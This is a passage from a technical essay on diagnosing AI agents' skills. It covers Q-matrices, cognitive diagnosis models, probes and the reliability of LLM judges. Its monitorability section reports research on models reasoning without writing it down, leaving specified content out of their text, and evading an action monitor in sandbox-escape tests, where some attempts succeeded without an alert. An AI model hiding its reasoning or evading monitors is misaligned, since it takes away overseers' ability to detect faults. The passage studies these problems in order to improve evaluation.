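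⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over every s in S

Suppose a shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card on file, and its customers will accept either. The evaluator asks one probe, "How did the customer pay?" Only some customers who paid by Mastercard have a gift card on file, but a refund to the Mastercard is acceptable for everyone who paid with one. The same is true of every other payment method, so this single probe passes the test.

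The question "Does the customer have a gift card on file?" fails this test because a "no" doesn't determine where the refund should go. Every customer who has a gift card can be refunded to it. Among those who don't, a customer who paid by Mastercard needs a refund to the Mastercard and one who paid by PayPal needs a refund to PayPal, so no single destination works for both.

The evaluator has to check the whole group at once, because comparing pairs can miss a problem. One customer might accept a refund to Mastercard or a gift card, another to a gift card or PayPal, and a third to PayPal or Mastercard. Any two of them share a destination, but no destination works for all three. The test also assumes fixed rules, so if the policy changes from task to task, the probes have to cover the policy as well.

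### Tasks whose probes determine the action

Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations that pass this test by construction. Half involve a household robot and half a support agent with a refund policy. Each situation has four ordered rules and a default action, and the agent must apply the first rule whose condition holds. The trajectory establishes eight yes-or-no facts, and later events overturn some of them. The rules depend on four of these facts, and the other four are distractors that each make some wrong action look plausible.

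The researchers checked every combination of the four relevant facts and confirmed that each leaves exactly one correct action out of nine. So if a system reads all four facts correctly but acts wrongly, a missing probe can't explain the error.

In the main comparison, the systems read the relevant facts with 97% to 100% accuracy. The table shows how often five of them chose the correct action when given different information.

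| System | Trajectory only | Trajectory plus irrelevant facts | Trajectory plus the system's own probe answers | All eight facts, no trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 75.1% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 70.5% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 75.7% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Vega-27B | 69.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 45.1% | 82.7% | 100% |

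JEV can read the facts and can apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often fails when it has to do both from a trajectory. Copying its own answers about the facts into the prompt recovers most of the lost accuracy. When a short program applied the rules to JEV's answers instead, accuracy reached 99.6%.

JEV's 251 errors also follow a pattern. In 125, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition also held. In 103, it acted on one of the distractors, and in 23, it chose the default although a rule applied. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the trajectory raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and removing the distractors raised it by 8. Rewording the observations made almost no difference. Removing the distractors raised accuracy by 33 points for Clef, another fast system, so distraction seems to be Clef's main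 problem.

GPT-6.1 erred mostly when it had misread the trajectory. In 60 of its 86 errors, it also got at least one of the four relevant facts wrong. Its accuracy scores alone look like a milder case of JEV's problem, since it chose correctly 92.8% of the time from the trajectory and every time from the facts alone. Adding its own answers about the facts to the trajectory only raised accuracy to 93.1%, because those answers repeated its misreadings. A developer should work on GPT-6.1's reading and on JEV's ability to combine what it has read.

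These results don't fit well with a Q-matrix that includes only reading and rules. SimpleJev and Gemma both read the facts well and apply the rules well to a list of facts, yet SimpleJev fails 45% of the full tasks and Gemma about 1%. In DINA, all agents with the required skills share one slip parameter on each item, so the model can't describe both agents. The Q-matrix seems to lack a skill, which we could call combining evidence.

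No item can test the skill of combining evidence on its own, because any task that requires it also requires reading and applying rules. One solution is to assume that an agent has the combining skill only if it has the other two. That leaves five profiles: neither basic skill, reading only, rules only, both basic skills, and all three. A reading item, a rules item and a full task are enough to tell the five apart, although estimating the error rates would take several items of each kind. Cai, Tu and Ding (2018), in *Theorems and Methods of a Complete Q Matrix With Attribute Hierarchies*, studied tests of skills that depend on each other in this way. In their simulations, leaving out one necessary type of item sharply reduced the accuracy of the related diagnoses.

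The agent's software also affects which skills a task needs. *LedgerAgent* puts its record of observed facts into the prompt, much as Li and colleagues did with JEV's answers. With this record and its policy check, agents succeeded more consistently in four areas of customer service. Such an agent may no longer need to combine much evidence to complete the refund task, so the task's row in the Q-matrix should change.

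### Why realistic tasks are harder to diagnose

Adding facts helped much less on the benchmark's ordinary situations. Li and colleagues gave the systems the correct answers to the benchmark's probes in 2,783 of these situations. JEV's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.6%, and most of the other fast systems gained between 3 and 7 points. JEV gained 2.1 points when the prompt contained its own answers instead, and 1.8 when it listed only the questions. Without the questions-only test, an evaluator might have credited JEV's answers with an improvement that came mostly from the questions.

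The researchers then wrote about 26 more detailed probes for each of 644 household situations. They asked where the agent was, where it had last seen each object it still needed, which places it had already searched and what its next sub-goal should be. The table shows how giving JEV the correct answers affected its choices, which were right 71.6% of the time without help.

| Information added | Change in JEV's accuracy |
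|---|---|
| Benchmark's original probe answers | +5.7 points |
| Facts needed for the decision | +5.3 points |
| Full summary of what the agent has observed | +4.7 points |
| Next sub-goal | +16.3 points |
| Facts needed for the decision and next sub-goal | +21.3 points |

JEV answered most of the factual questions almost perfectly but named the right sub-goal only 66.8% of the time. In 41% of its errors, it got every fact right but the sub-goal wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that JEV's remaining errors on these tasks are planning errors.

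However, the sub-goal is a much bigger hint than a fact. The researchers derived it from the correct actions, so "take a needed object" rules out most of the available options, and even an agent that plans well would probably gain something from it. The difference between systems is better evidence of a planning problem, because Gemma and Clef gained only about 6 points from the same hint. In another 37% of JEV's errors, it answered both the factual questions and the sub-goal question correctly but still chose the wrong action, so a "planning" column in the Q-matrix wouldn't explain all of its errors.

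Extra information can also lower accuracy. In some situations, the agent had seen one object it needed but not another. Adding the decision facts, including a list of unsearched places, cut Gemma's accuracy in these situations from 65.9% to 34.1%, because it went searching instead of fetching the object it had already seen. An evaluator who supplies information to isolate a skill should check that the information hasn't created a new difficulty.

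### Changing one thing at a time

An agent that has the skill should respond to changes that matter and ignore changes that don't. The table gives examples for the refund task.

| Change | Response of an agent with the skill | Shortcut the change can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A different original payment method | Sends the refund there | Sending every refund to a gift card |
| A different customer name | Makes the same decision | Reacting to any change |
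| A different refund policy | Follows the new policy | Relying on policies common in training data |
| No earlier messages or records | Can no longer choose reliably | Guessing from the latest message |
| Extra facts about other orders | Makes the same decision | Acting on whatever stands out |

The first two changes should be used together. Li and colleagues edited one observation in household tasks so that the right action changed (a relevant edit), and made a separate edit that left it the same (an irrelevant edit). Gemma, Clef and Cygnet changed their decision after 91% to 96% of the relevant edits, and JEV after 71%. OpenAI Decisions changed after 64% of the relevant edits but also after 20% of the irrelevant ones, so some of its apparently correct responses may have been due to instability. In the experiment with customer records described earlier, four systems often failed to switch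 actions, but Eikos-27B switched after 72% of the relevant edits and never after an irrelevant one.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) uses an even smaller edit as its control. In its tasks, agents see whether a file is locked, and the researchers edit what an agent's written reasoning says about the lock. The control edit only changes "locked" to "LOCKED", which alters the text but not its meaning.

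Changing a rule shows whether an agent follows the instructions or its habits. When Li and colleagues changed the cooking rules in a text game, the strong systems followed the new rules in at least 89% of situations. Kev-9B followed them in 83% but never answered all the probes about the rules correctly. It may know the rules only partly, or the way the probes are posed may not suit it.

An agent can also state a new rule and then ignore it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives an example in which the agent must work out a ticket's original price from its discounted price of 18.8, after the multiplier has changed from 0.2 to 0.1. The agent writes that the multiplier is 0.1 and then calculates "18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0". The right answer is 188, and 94 is the result with the old multiplier. The agent would pass a process check for noticing the new rule, so the evaluator needs a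 separate mark for using it.

An agent's response to a rule change is easier to interpret when the agent couldn't have known the rule beforehand. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a customer-support benchmark, uses thresholds, deadlines and labels specific to an invented company, so knowing how airlines usually work isn't enough. After each update, it sorts tickets into those affected by a changed rule, those whose rules stayed the same and those that need a new rule. An agent that fails only the first group is probably still applying old rules. If it also starts to fail the second group, the update has disrupted something it could do before.

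Removing the history shows whether a task tests memory of earlier events. In one set of household tasks that depend on an earlier observation, JEV's accuracy fell from 87% to 14% without the history. In the grid world, JEV's accuracy fell only from 73% to 70% and Gemma's rose from 76% to 80%, because the current view is usually enough to choose the next step. These items shouldn't have a 1 in a column for reading the history, even though the agent receives it.

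### Allowing for other right answers

Variants can mislead if the answer key is too narrow. Suppose two refund destinations are equally acceptable, a capable agent chooses each half the time, and the key lists only one. The agent will appear to slip on half of its attempts. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by accepting the first action of every shortest plan they could derive from what the agent had seen, but in replays they still found optimal actions missing from the key.

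Process standards can also penalize valid methods. *DynSTEER* (2026) says that most trajectory evaluators compare an agent with a single reference path, and objects that this penalizes legitimate exploration. On all ten versions of the fraction problems by Zhang, Jin and Xue, GPT-4o mini started to subtract before it borrowed from the whole number, while the other models borrowed first. Both methods use the same skills, so a check on the order of steps would mark down a valid one.

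It is better to judge a plan by whether its route could work. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) lets a judge fault a plan for a missing prerequisite or an unavailable result, but not merely for differing from the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's judgments matched those of human markers on 50 of 54 valid plans that took another route (92.6%).

Different routes to the same outcome may also require different skills. An agent that asks the customer how they paid can complete the refund without reading the order record, so a pass is weak evidence that it can read the record correctly. The evaluator can block that route by making the simulated customer unable to remember. If the route is acceptable in real work, it would be better to record which route the agent took and give each route its own row in the Q-matrix.

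### Can AI tools write the Q-matrix?

Human experts often disagree about which skills an item needs. Du, Shen and Ma (2026), in *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, report that when seven specialists coded a 20-item English reading test for eight skills, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.569 at first and 0.833 after discussion. Several research groups have tried language models as a faster alternative to expert coding.

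The results vary a lot between models. Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, gave AI tools the training materials that four human experts had used for another reading test. They compared the tools' Q-matrices with one that earlier researchers had built from expert judgment and students' accounts of their thinking, and had checked against students' answers. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.63, higher than any of the four experts, while the other tools scored between 0.12 and 0.33. In January 2026, newer versions scored between 0.16 and 0.42, below all four experts, so an evaluator can't assume that a newer model will write a better Q-matrix. One of the newer versions, ChatGPT 5.2, marked no item as depending on vocabulary or syntax.

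Fractions look easier, but agreement figures can overstate how well the tools do. Zhang, Jin and Xue had four language models produce 2,000 Q-matrices for 11 fraction problems and four skills. For half of them, they asked the model for the whole table at once. For the rest, the model solved each problem and labelled every step with the skill it used. After they combined repeated runs by majority, the direct tables matched the expert table on 87.7% of entries and the step-labelled tables on 80.9%. But 32 of the 44 entries in the expert table are 1s, so a table of all 1s would match on 73%.

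The entries were also unstable. Across 100 runs with the same settings, an average of 25% of the entries changed at least once with the direct method and 41% with labelled steps. None of the 2,000 tables met the three conditions for DINA, and neither did the expert table, because every problem that needed another skill also needed basic subtraction. This limit comes from the problems, so filling in the table more carefully would not remove it.

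One advantage of labelled steps is that a reviewer can see where an entry came from. The researchers found several cases where a model carried out an operation but labelled the step with a different skill. They also wrote six problems that did not need one or more of the skills, such as a subtraction with no borrowing. With runs combined, each model got at least 23 of the 24 entries right, compared with 15 for a table of all 1s. Evaluators could test an AI tool on agent tasks in the same way, by removing the need for a skill and checking whether the tool removes the 1 for that skill.

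Experts can be wrong, so a table can also be tested by how well it fits students' answers. Zhang, Jin and Xue did this with the answers of 536 students. One AI table that matched the experts on 82% of entries fit the answers slightly better than the experts' own table, while another that matched on 80% fit far worse. The better-fitting AI table still gave 36% of students a different skill profile than the experts' table did. Two statistical checks flagged the same three entries in the expert table as possible mistakes, and the AI tables had usually left out two of those three.

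Du and colleagues got their best results by having two experts revise a skill table drafted by DeepSeek. The draft listed at least one unnecessary skill for five of the 20 items, and it listed six skills for one item. Of the six tables tested, only the revised one fit the answers of 1,083 learners well by the study's main measure. With that table, the model classified an estimated 71% of learners correctly on all eight skills, compared with 69% for the unrevised draft and 57% for the experts' original table. These estimates come from the fitted model itself, because the learners' true skills are unknown. By BIC, which penalizes complexity, the experts' original table was still the best.

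Language models can also revise a table after seeing how well it fits the data. In *Leveraging LLM Tool Calling for Automating Q-Matrix Construction in Cognitive Diagnosis Analysis*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did this for a 13-item social anxiety questionnaire. Giving Claude the fitted item parameters slightly improved its agreement with the established table, and the revised tables were about as good as those from a standard statistical method.

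Most of these studies checked the tables against people's responses, and two had more than 500 people, a sample size few agent evaluations could match. But an evaluator can test a Q-matrix entry more directly with agents. If an item has a 1 for reading, supplying the facts should help agents that fail the reading probes. If it doesn't, the 1 may be wrong, or the agents may also lack another skill the item needs. This test would be hard to run with students because they may remember the item from their first attempt, but an agent can start again with no memory of it.

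## Can the process mark be trusted?

Even a well-designed task can mislead an evaluator if the process mark is wrong. The marker, often a language model acting as a judge, may misjudge the agent's written reasoning. Or it may judge that reasoning correctly when something else produced the action. Comparing the judge's marks with people's marks can expose the first problem but not the second, because people who read the same text can't tell what produced the action either.

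### When most of the flags are false

Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tasks, 100 of them by a faulty process. A judge flags 80% of the faulty passes and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Judge flags a fault | Judge flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty process | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound process | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The judge flags faults in 17% of passes, although only 10% have them, and 90 of its 170 flags (53%) are false. Its overall accuracy of 89% is a poor guide to this problem, because a judge that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

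OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* avoids that problem by multiplying the share of faulty cases a monitor catches by the share of sound cases it clears. The judge above scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that never flags a case scores 0. A judge that catches 90% and clears 80% also scores 0.72, but it would flag 27% of passes, and two thirds of those flags would be false. Evaluators should therefore publish both rates.

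With both rates, an evaluator can correct the total in the same way as a pass rate for luck:

true fault rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%.

The correction doesn't show which flags are false, and a joint model needs to know how far to trust each one. The model can include the judge as an extra step, by adding up the two possibilities for the true process mark R:

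P(judge's mark, A | skills) = Σ P(judge's mark | R) × P(R, A | skills)

In the earlier one-skill example, an agent with both marks right had a 0.87 probability of having the skill, and one with a lucky-correct result had a 0.16 probability. If the process marks come from this judge, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.81 and 0.32. This assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on the outcome.

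### Estimating the judge's errors

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, extend this idea to several markers. They give each one a confusion matrix, a table of how often the marker uses each label when a given label is correct. Suppose three judges with the error rates above work independently, and two of them flag a pass. The calculation is

faulty: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128

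sound: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081

so the probability of a fault is 0.0128 / 0.0209, or 0.61. A majority vote would count the process as faulty. STABLEVAL would give the agent 0.39 of a point, and it averages these fractions to score the agent. Dawid–Skene, an older method, also estimates confusion matrices, but in the version that Bonagiri and colleagues use for comparison it then settles on one label for each item.

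STABLEVAL can estimate the matrices without knowing the correct labels. It starts from the majority vote and then uses the EM algorithm, which analysts also use to fit DINA. One judge isn't enough, because the reported 17% could come from a perfect judge and a true fault rate of 17%, or from a judge that flags 17% of sound passes when the agent has no faults. Three independent judges supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, just as three items do for one skill in DINA.

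But AI judges may not make independent errors. If three judges all accept the same plausible but false claim, their agreement will raise the model's estimates of their accuracy. Bonagiri and colleagues tested their method on labels from human annotators, so their results don't establish how well it works with AI judges. The method also assumes that each marker has the same error rates for every agent, so it can't represent a judge that is more lenient towards its own transcripts. This may have been a problem in the study by Cao and colleagues, where GPT-5 judged itself.

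Humans therefore need to mark some of the passes, including both passes the judge cleared and passes it flagged. The human check in that study did not cover both.

Suppose people mark 200 random passes by earlier agents and find about 20 faulty. The judge's catch rate is then uncertain by about 18 percentage points and its false-flag rate by about 4. If the judge marks 1,000 passes by a new agent, the corrected fault rate would be 10%, give or take 7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, because most passes are sound. If the judge really flags 12% of sound passes, the corrected fault rate should be 7%.

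People could get a better estimate by marking 200 of the new agent's own passes and ignoring the judge, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Marking 100 passes the judge flagged and 100 it cleared, then weighting the results by how common each group is, would reduce the margin to about 3 points. Human marks from earlier agents save work only if the evaluator can reuse them many times.

Reusing them is risky because the judge's error rates may change from one agent to the next. Suppose a new agent also has a 10% fault rate, but the judge flags 20% of its sound passes because its writing style is unfamiliar. The judge would report a fault rate of 26%. The old correction would lower this only to 23%, so the new agent would appear more than twice as faulty as the previous one.

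The low agreement in the audit of unearned passes suggests that human marks can also be wrong, so at least two people should mark part of the sample.

### Testing the judges with IRT

An evaluator can check how consistent a judge is before collecting any human marks. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether trivial changes to a judge's instructions affect its scores. They gave seven AI judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The judges scored summaries, conversations, answers to users and images on 20 criteria.

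The researchers used Samejima's graded response model, with the prompt version p in place of the test item and the quality of the work, θ, in place of ability:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ − β_pk)))

The threshold β is the quality at which a judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or better, and α is how sharply the judge separates good work from bad. The work is the same under every version of the prompt, so its quality, θ, is too.

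Choi and colleagues then calculated two figures for each judge and criterion. The first measures how much the spread in quality among works with the same score changes between prompt versions, relative to the average spread. They accept values up to 0.10. The second is the reliability of the quality estimates, which they require to be at least 0.70.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on six of the 20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three. A judge can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. When Gemini checked whether summaries were consistent with their sources, wording made little difference (0.07), but its reliability was only 0.55. On images, its reliability was above 0.9, but wording made a much larger difference (1.0 or more).

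Even a reliable judge may measure the wrong thing. The image judges had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their scores barely correlated with people's scores. A process judge could likewise reward tidy prose very consistently.

In further tests on conversations, more detailed prompts generally made the judges less sensitive to wording. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's sensitivity on naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01, but it made GPT-4o mini more sensitive on all five criteria. Evaluators should therefore test the judge and prompt they plan to use. These judges are older models, and newer ones may do better.

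### Which cases are hard to judge?

A judge's average error rate can hide large differences between cases. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) treated AI graders as test-takers and students' science answers as items. Seventeen open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, sorted the answers into five categories, including "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct". A grader passed an item if it chose the same category as the experts. The researchers fitted a Rasch model with an extra term shared by answers to the same question, like the term γ described earlier.

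On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, the grader Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.1%. Picking one of the five categories at random would give 20%. The scores are low partly because the method counts an answer as hard when these same graders get it wrong.

As answers got harder, the graders more often marked other kinds of answer as "partially correct". They also often marked hard answers that were partially correct as "correct". If a process judge behaves the same way, a middle score may mean either that the agent's reasoning was half right or that the judge couldn't decide. A partial-credit model would treat both as the same level of performance.

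Hard answers also tended to resemble the reference answer less. An agent that uses a valid but unusual method may therefore get the least trustworthy process marks.

An evaluator might hope to handle the hard cases by sending them to people. That works best if someone can predict which cases AI judges find hard, and human experience may be a poor guide. In October 2026, the same group compared AI judges with people in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen open models and eight people rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted the same model to each group separately:

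log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Like Masters's model, this one compares neighbouring scores. Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the criterion's severity, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next. With only two possible scores, work with a 50% chance of the higher score from an average rater has a 27% chance from a rater one unit more severe. The model can therefore adjust for strict and lenient raters, provided each rater is equally strict with everyone.

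After these adjustments, the researchers measured how far the ratings of each summary fell from the model's predictions. They counted a case as hard if this gap was above the median for its group. AI and human estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the gaps correlated at only 0.15 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. Cases that were easy for people and hard for the AI judges made up 23% of the total, close to the 25% expected if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated.

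When the comparison was limited to the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for difficulty was still only 0.09. Random variation in the ratings would also lower these correlations, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

AI judges and people differed most on consistency and coherence. Consistency was hard for the AI judges in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%, while coherence was hard for the AI judges in 34.8% and for people in 57.3%. Judging consistency means checking a summary against its source, which is similar to checking whether an agent reported a customer's record accurately, so AI judges may be least steady on a common kind of process mark. But a large gap means only that the ratings were hard to predict, and they may still have been right. The judges were also fairly small models rating summaries,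 and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on agents' trajectories.

### Stated reasons and actual decisions

An evaluator can avoid some judge error by asking the agent to state its reasoning in a form that a program can check. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, did this with poker. Before each decision, the agent wrote four labelled lines: its chance of winning the hand, the pot odds, the rule for deciding and the decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot including that cost. The prompt supplied the rule:

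- Fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds.
- Raise if it is more than 0.05 above them.
- Otherwise call, which means matching the current bet.

A simulation estimated the true chance of winning, and a program applied a similar rule to get a reference action. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose this action in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Wang could classify 653 of its 731 errors:

| Source of the error | Share of Haiku's errors | Share of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors |
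|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of winning was wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Inputs were plausible but the decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its stated rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above 0.217, but it called, describing the hand as having "marginal strength". Haiku misapplied its rule 218 times, and 99.5% of those errors were, like this one, too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the misapplication rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An outcome mark alone would not distinguish a model that misjudges its cards from one that doesn't follow its own calculation.

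The breakdown is only partly independent of the reference policy, although Wang describes it as independent. The program can check a decision against the agent's own numbers and rule without knowing the best move. But Wang used the reference action to select the errors and the simulation to decide which inputs were wrong. The study therefore leaves out decisions that were correct by luck, such as when a wrong estimate and a broken rule happen to lead to the reference action. The rule also simplifies good poker, so some of Haiku's caution may have been sensible even though it contradicted the rule Haiku had just stated.

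The study also shows that a marking program can easily create false mismatches. When a program searched Haiku's ordinary reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", the stated decision seemed to contradict the action 26.4% of the time, often because the program had picked up an option that the agent mentioned and then rejected. With a labelled decision line, the rate was 0.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%. An analyst who entered the marks from the phrase search into a diagnostic model would have estimated a high slip rate for a step that almost never failed.

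But close agreement between the decision line and the action doesn't show that the reasoning produced either. An agent could decide first and write the numbers afterwards. Haiku's misapplications suggest that its stated numbers were at most part of how it decided, since something else overrode them. The labelled format may also have changed how the agent decided. DeepSeek-Reasoner produced a readable decision line in only 62% of its responses, so its figures may not represent the other 38%.

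### Reasoning that the agent doesn't write down

Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't solve the problem without it, but models now need it for fewer problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

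One test used maths problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models in the test was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and gave a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model solved so many of the tasks.

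OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links a model's ability to reason without writing it down to the early training in which it learns to predict text. Models that predict text better can do more of this unwritten reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Later training can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model, but they expect the written reasoning of more capable models to become harder to monitor.

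Unwritten reasoning is missing data. Suppose an agent's process is sound on 90% of tasks, but it writes out its reasoning on only 60% of them. If its process is equally sound whether or not it writes out its reasoning, then counting the tasks without written reasoning as failures gives a process score of 54%, and counting them as successes gives 94%. Leaving them out gives the correct score of 90%, but only under that assumption. An agent may write less on tasks it finds easy, in which case the remaining tasks would make its process look worse than it is.

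It is harder to notice that an agent has left some things out of its text than that it has written nothing. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to. But if a new agent left more of its faults out of the text, the judge's catch rate would fall. Suppose it fell from 80% to 40% while the true fault rate stayed at 10%. The judge's reported fault rate would be 13%, which the old correction would turn into 4%. The agent's fault rate would then seem to have fallen by more than half, even though only its text had changed.

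The evaluator can't fix this by discounting each model's process mark by a single amount based on how well the model controls its text. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared that control with how well monitors did on six evaluations of 12 models, and the relationship between the two depended on the evaluation and the kind of control.

A model's text may also be good evidence of what steps it took but poor evidence of why it gave its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes these two questions. In the refund case, an agent might describe how it looked up the payment method and applied the policy, but not mention that the customer's request for a Mastercard refund swayed it. A mark for the stated steps could be correct and still miss the cause of the error.

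### Text, steps or probes?

The three kinds of process evidence fail in different ways:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | An inference that doesn't follow, such as a misapplied rule | Reasoning the agent left out, or reasons it made up after choosing | A person or AI judge, or a program if the agent uses labelled lines |
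| Observable steps | What the agent opened, changed and told the user, even if its reasoning doesn't mention it | Why the agent acted, and whether it understood what it opened | A program for simple rules, a judge for the rest |
| Probes | Whether the agent can read a fact or state a rule | Whether it used the fact, and anything the evaluator didn't ask | A program, with answers from the database or simulator |

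Observable steps are hardest to fake when a program can check them against a log, for example to confirm that an agent verified a customer's identity before changing an account. They are less dependable when a judge has to recognize a fault in a complicated sequence. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while an AI monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The Mythos figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Step-based marks can therefore also become less accurate as agents improve, although the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

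Probes avoid most judge error and work for agents that write no reasoning. But to find out whether an agent used the facts it can report, the evaluator still has to edit those facts, as in the earlier experiments with household tasks and customer records.

A model like STABLEVAL is poorly suited to reconciling the three kinds of evidence about the process because it assumes a single correct label behind all the marks. If an agent answers the probe about payment correctly but writes that the policy allows a Mastercard refund, both marks can be accurate, because the agent can read the record but has misapplied the rule. The model would treat the disagreement between the marks as marker error.

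An evaluator would do better to give each kind of evidence its own row in the Q-matrix and its own error rates. The evaluator could use a probe to test reading, a labelled statement to test whether the decision follows from the rule, and the log to test whether the agent carried out the required checks. If an agent writes nothing, the evaluator can still use the probes and the log, and should record the mark for written reasoning as missing instead of as a failure.

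## Do these models work on AI systems?

Several research groups have fitted diagnostic models to language models' results, nearly always scoring each question only on whether the answer was right. Their findings suggest what to expect from adding a process score. The fitted skill profiles can be very repeatable and are sometimes useful, but little evidence so far shows that they measure the skills they are named for.

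### Skill profiles of language models

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks of maths, science, reasoning and instruction-following. To build the Q-matrix, they had GPT-4o mini list the skills each question needed, then used a clustering program to merge the resulting 13,276 different phrases into 100 skills.

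Their method, SkillEval, estimates each language model's mastery of each skill on a scale from 0 to 1. For every skill that a question needs, it calculates

slope × (mastery − difficulty)

and a neural network turns these values into a probability of a correct answer. The network's design ensures that more mastery never lowers this probability. SkillEval estimates the slope and difficulties from the question's text, so it can make predictions about questions that no model has answered.

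The network is free to learn how skills combine. On a puzzle about people trading books, language models with both required skills succeeded 74% of the time, while those with only one succeeded 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which skill they had. This is close to DINA's "and" rule. On an instruction-following question, models with only the word-count skill did as well as those with both (97% and 93%), which is closer to DINO's "or" rule.

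Three other studies differ in size and in how they define skills. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* fits DINA itself to difficult maths problems. It groups problems with similar text and solutions to get a draft Q-matrix, then revises it using the models' answers. *Beyond Scores* applies a neural network much like SkillEval's to three maths benchmarks. For *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three finance specialists write questions based on the Chinese accountancy exam.

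| Study | Language models | Questions | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | A language model, then clustering |
| *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis* | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Clustering, then revision from the answers |
| *Beyond Scores* | 41 | Three maths benchmarks | 35 | A language model, with expert checks |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Experts |

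The profiles can distinguish between models with similar overall scores. Kuang and colleagues found that Doubao and Gemini scored similarly on an existing finance benchmark, but Doubao was stronger on Chinese regulations and Gemini was stronger on leases and debt restructuring.

However, their test has only three questions for each concept. A language model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right for about nine of the 70 concepts and all three wrong for about another nine. Their statistical model reduces this problem by sharing information between concepts, but that helps only if the concepts are related. The experts agreed almost perfectly on which concepts the questions test (0.937 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their agreement doesn't show how precisely three answers measure a concept.

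### Stable, predictive or valid?

A profile is stable if repeating the analysis gives the same result. It is predictive if it helps forecast new answers, and valid if it measures the skills it is meant to measure. A profile can be stable or predictive without being valid.

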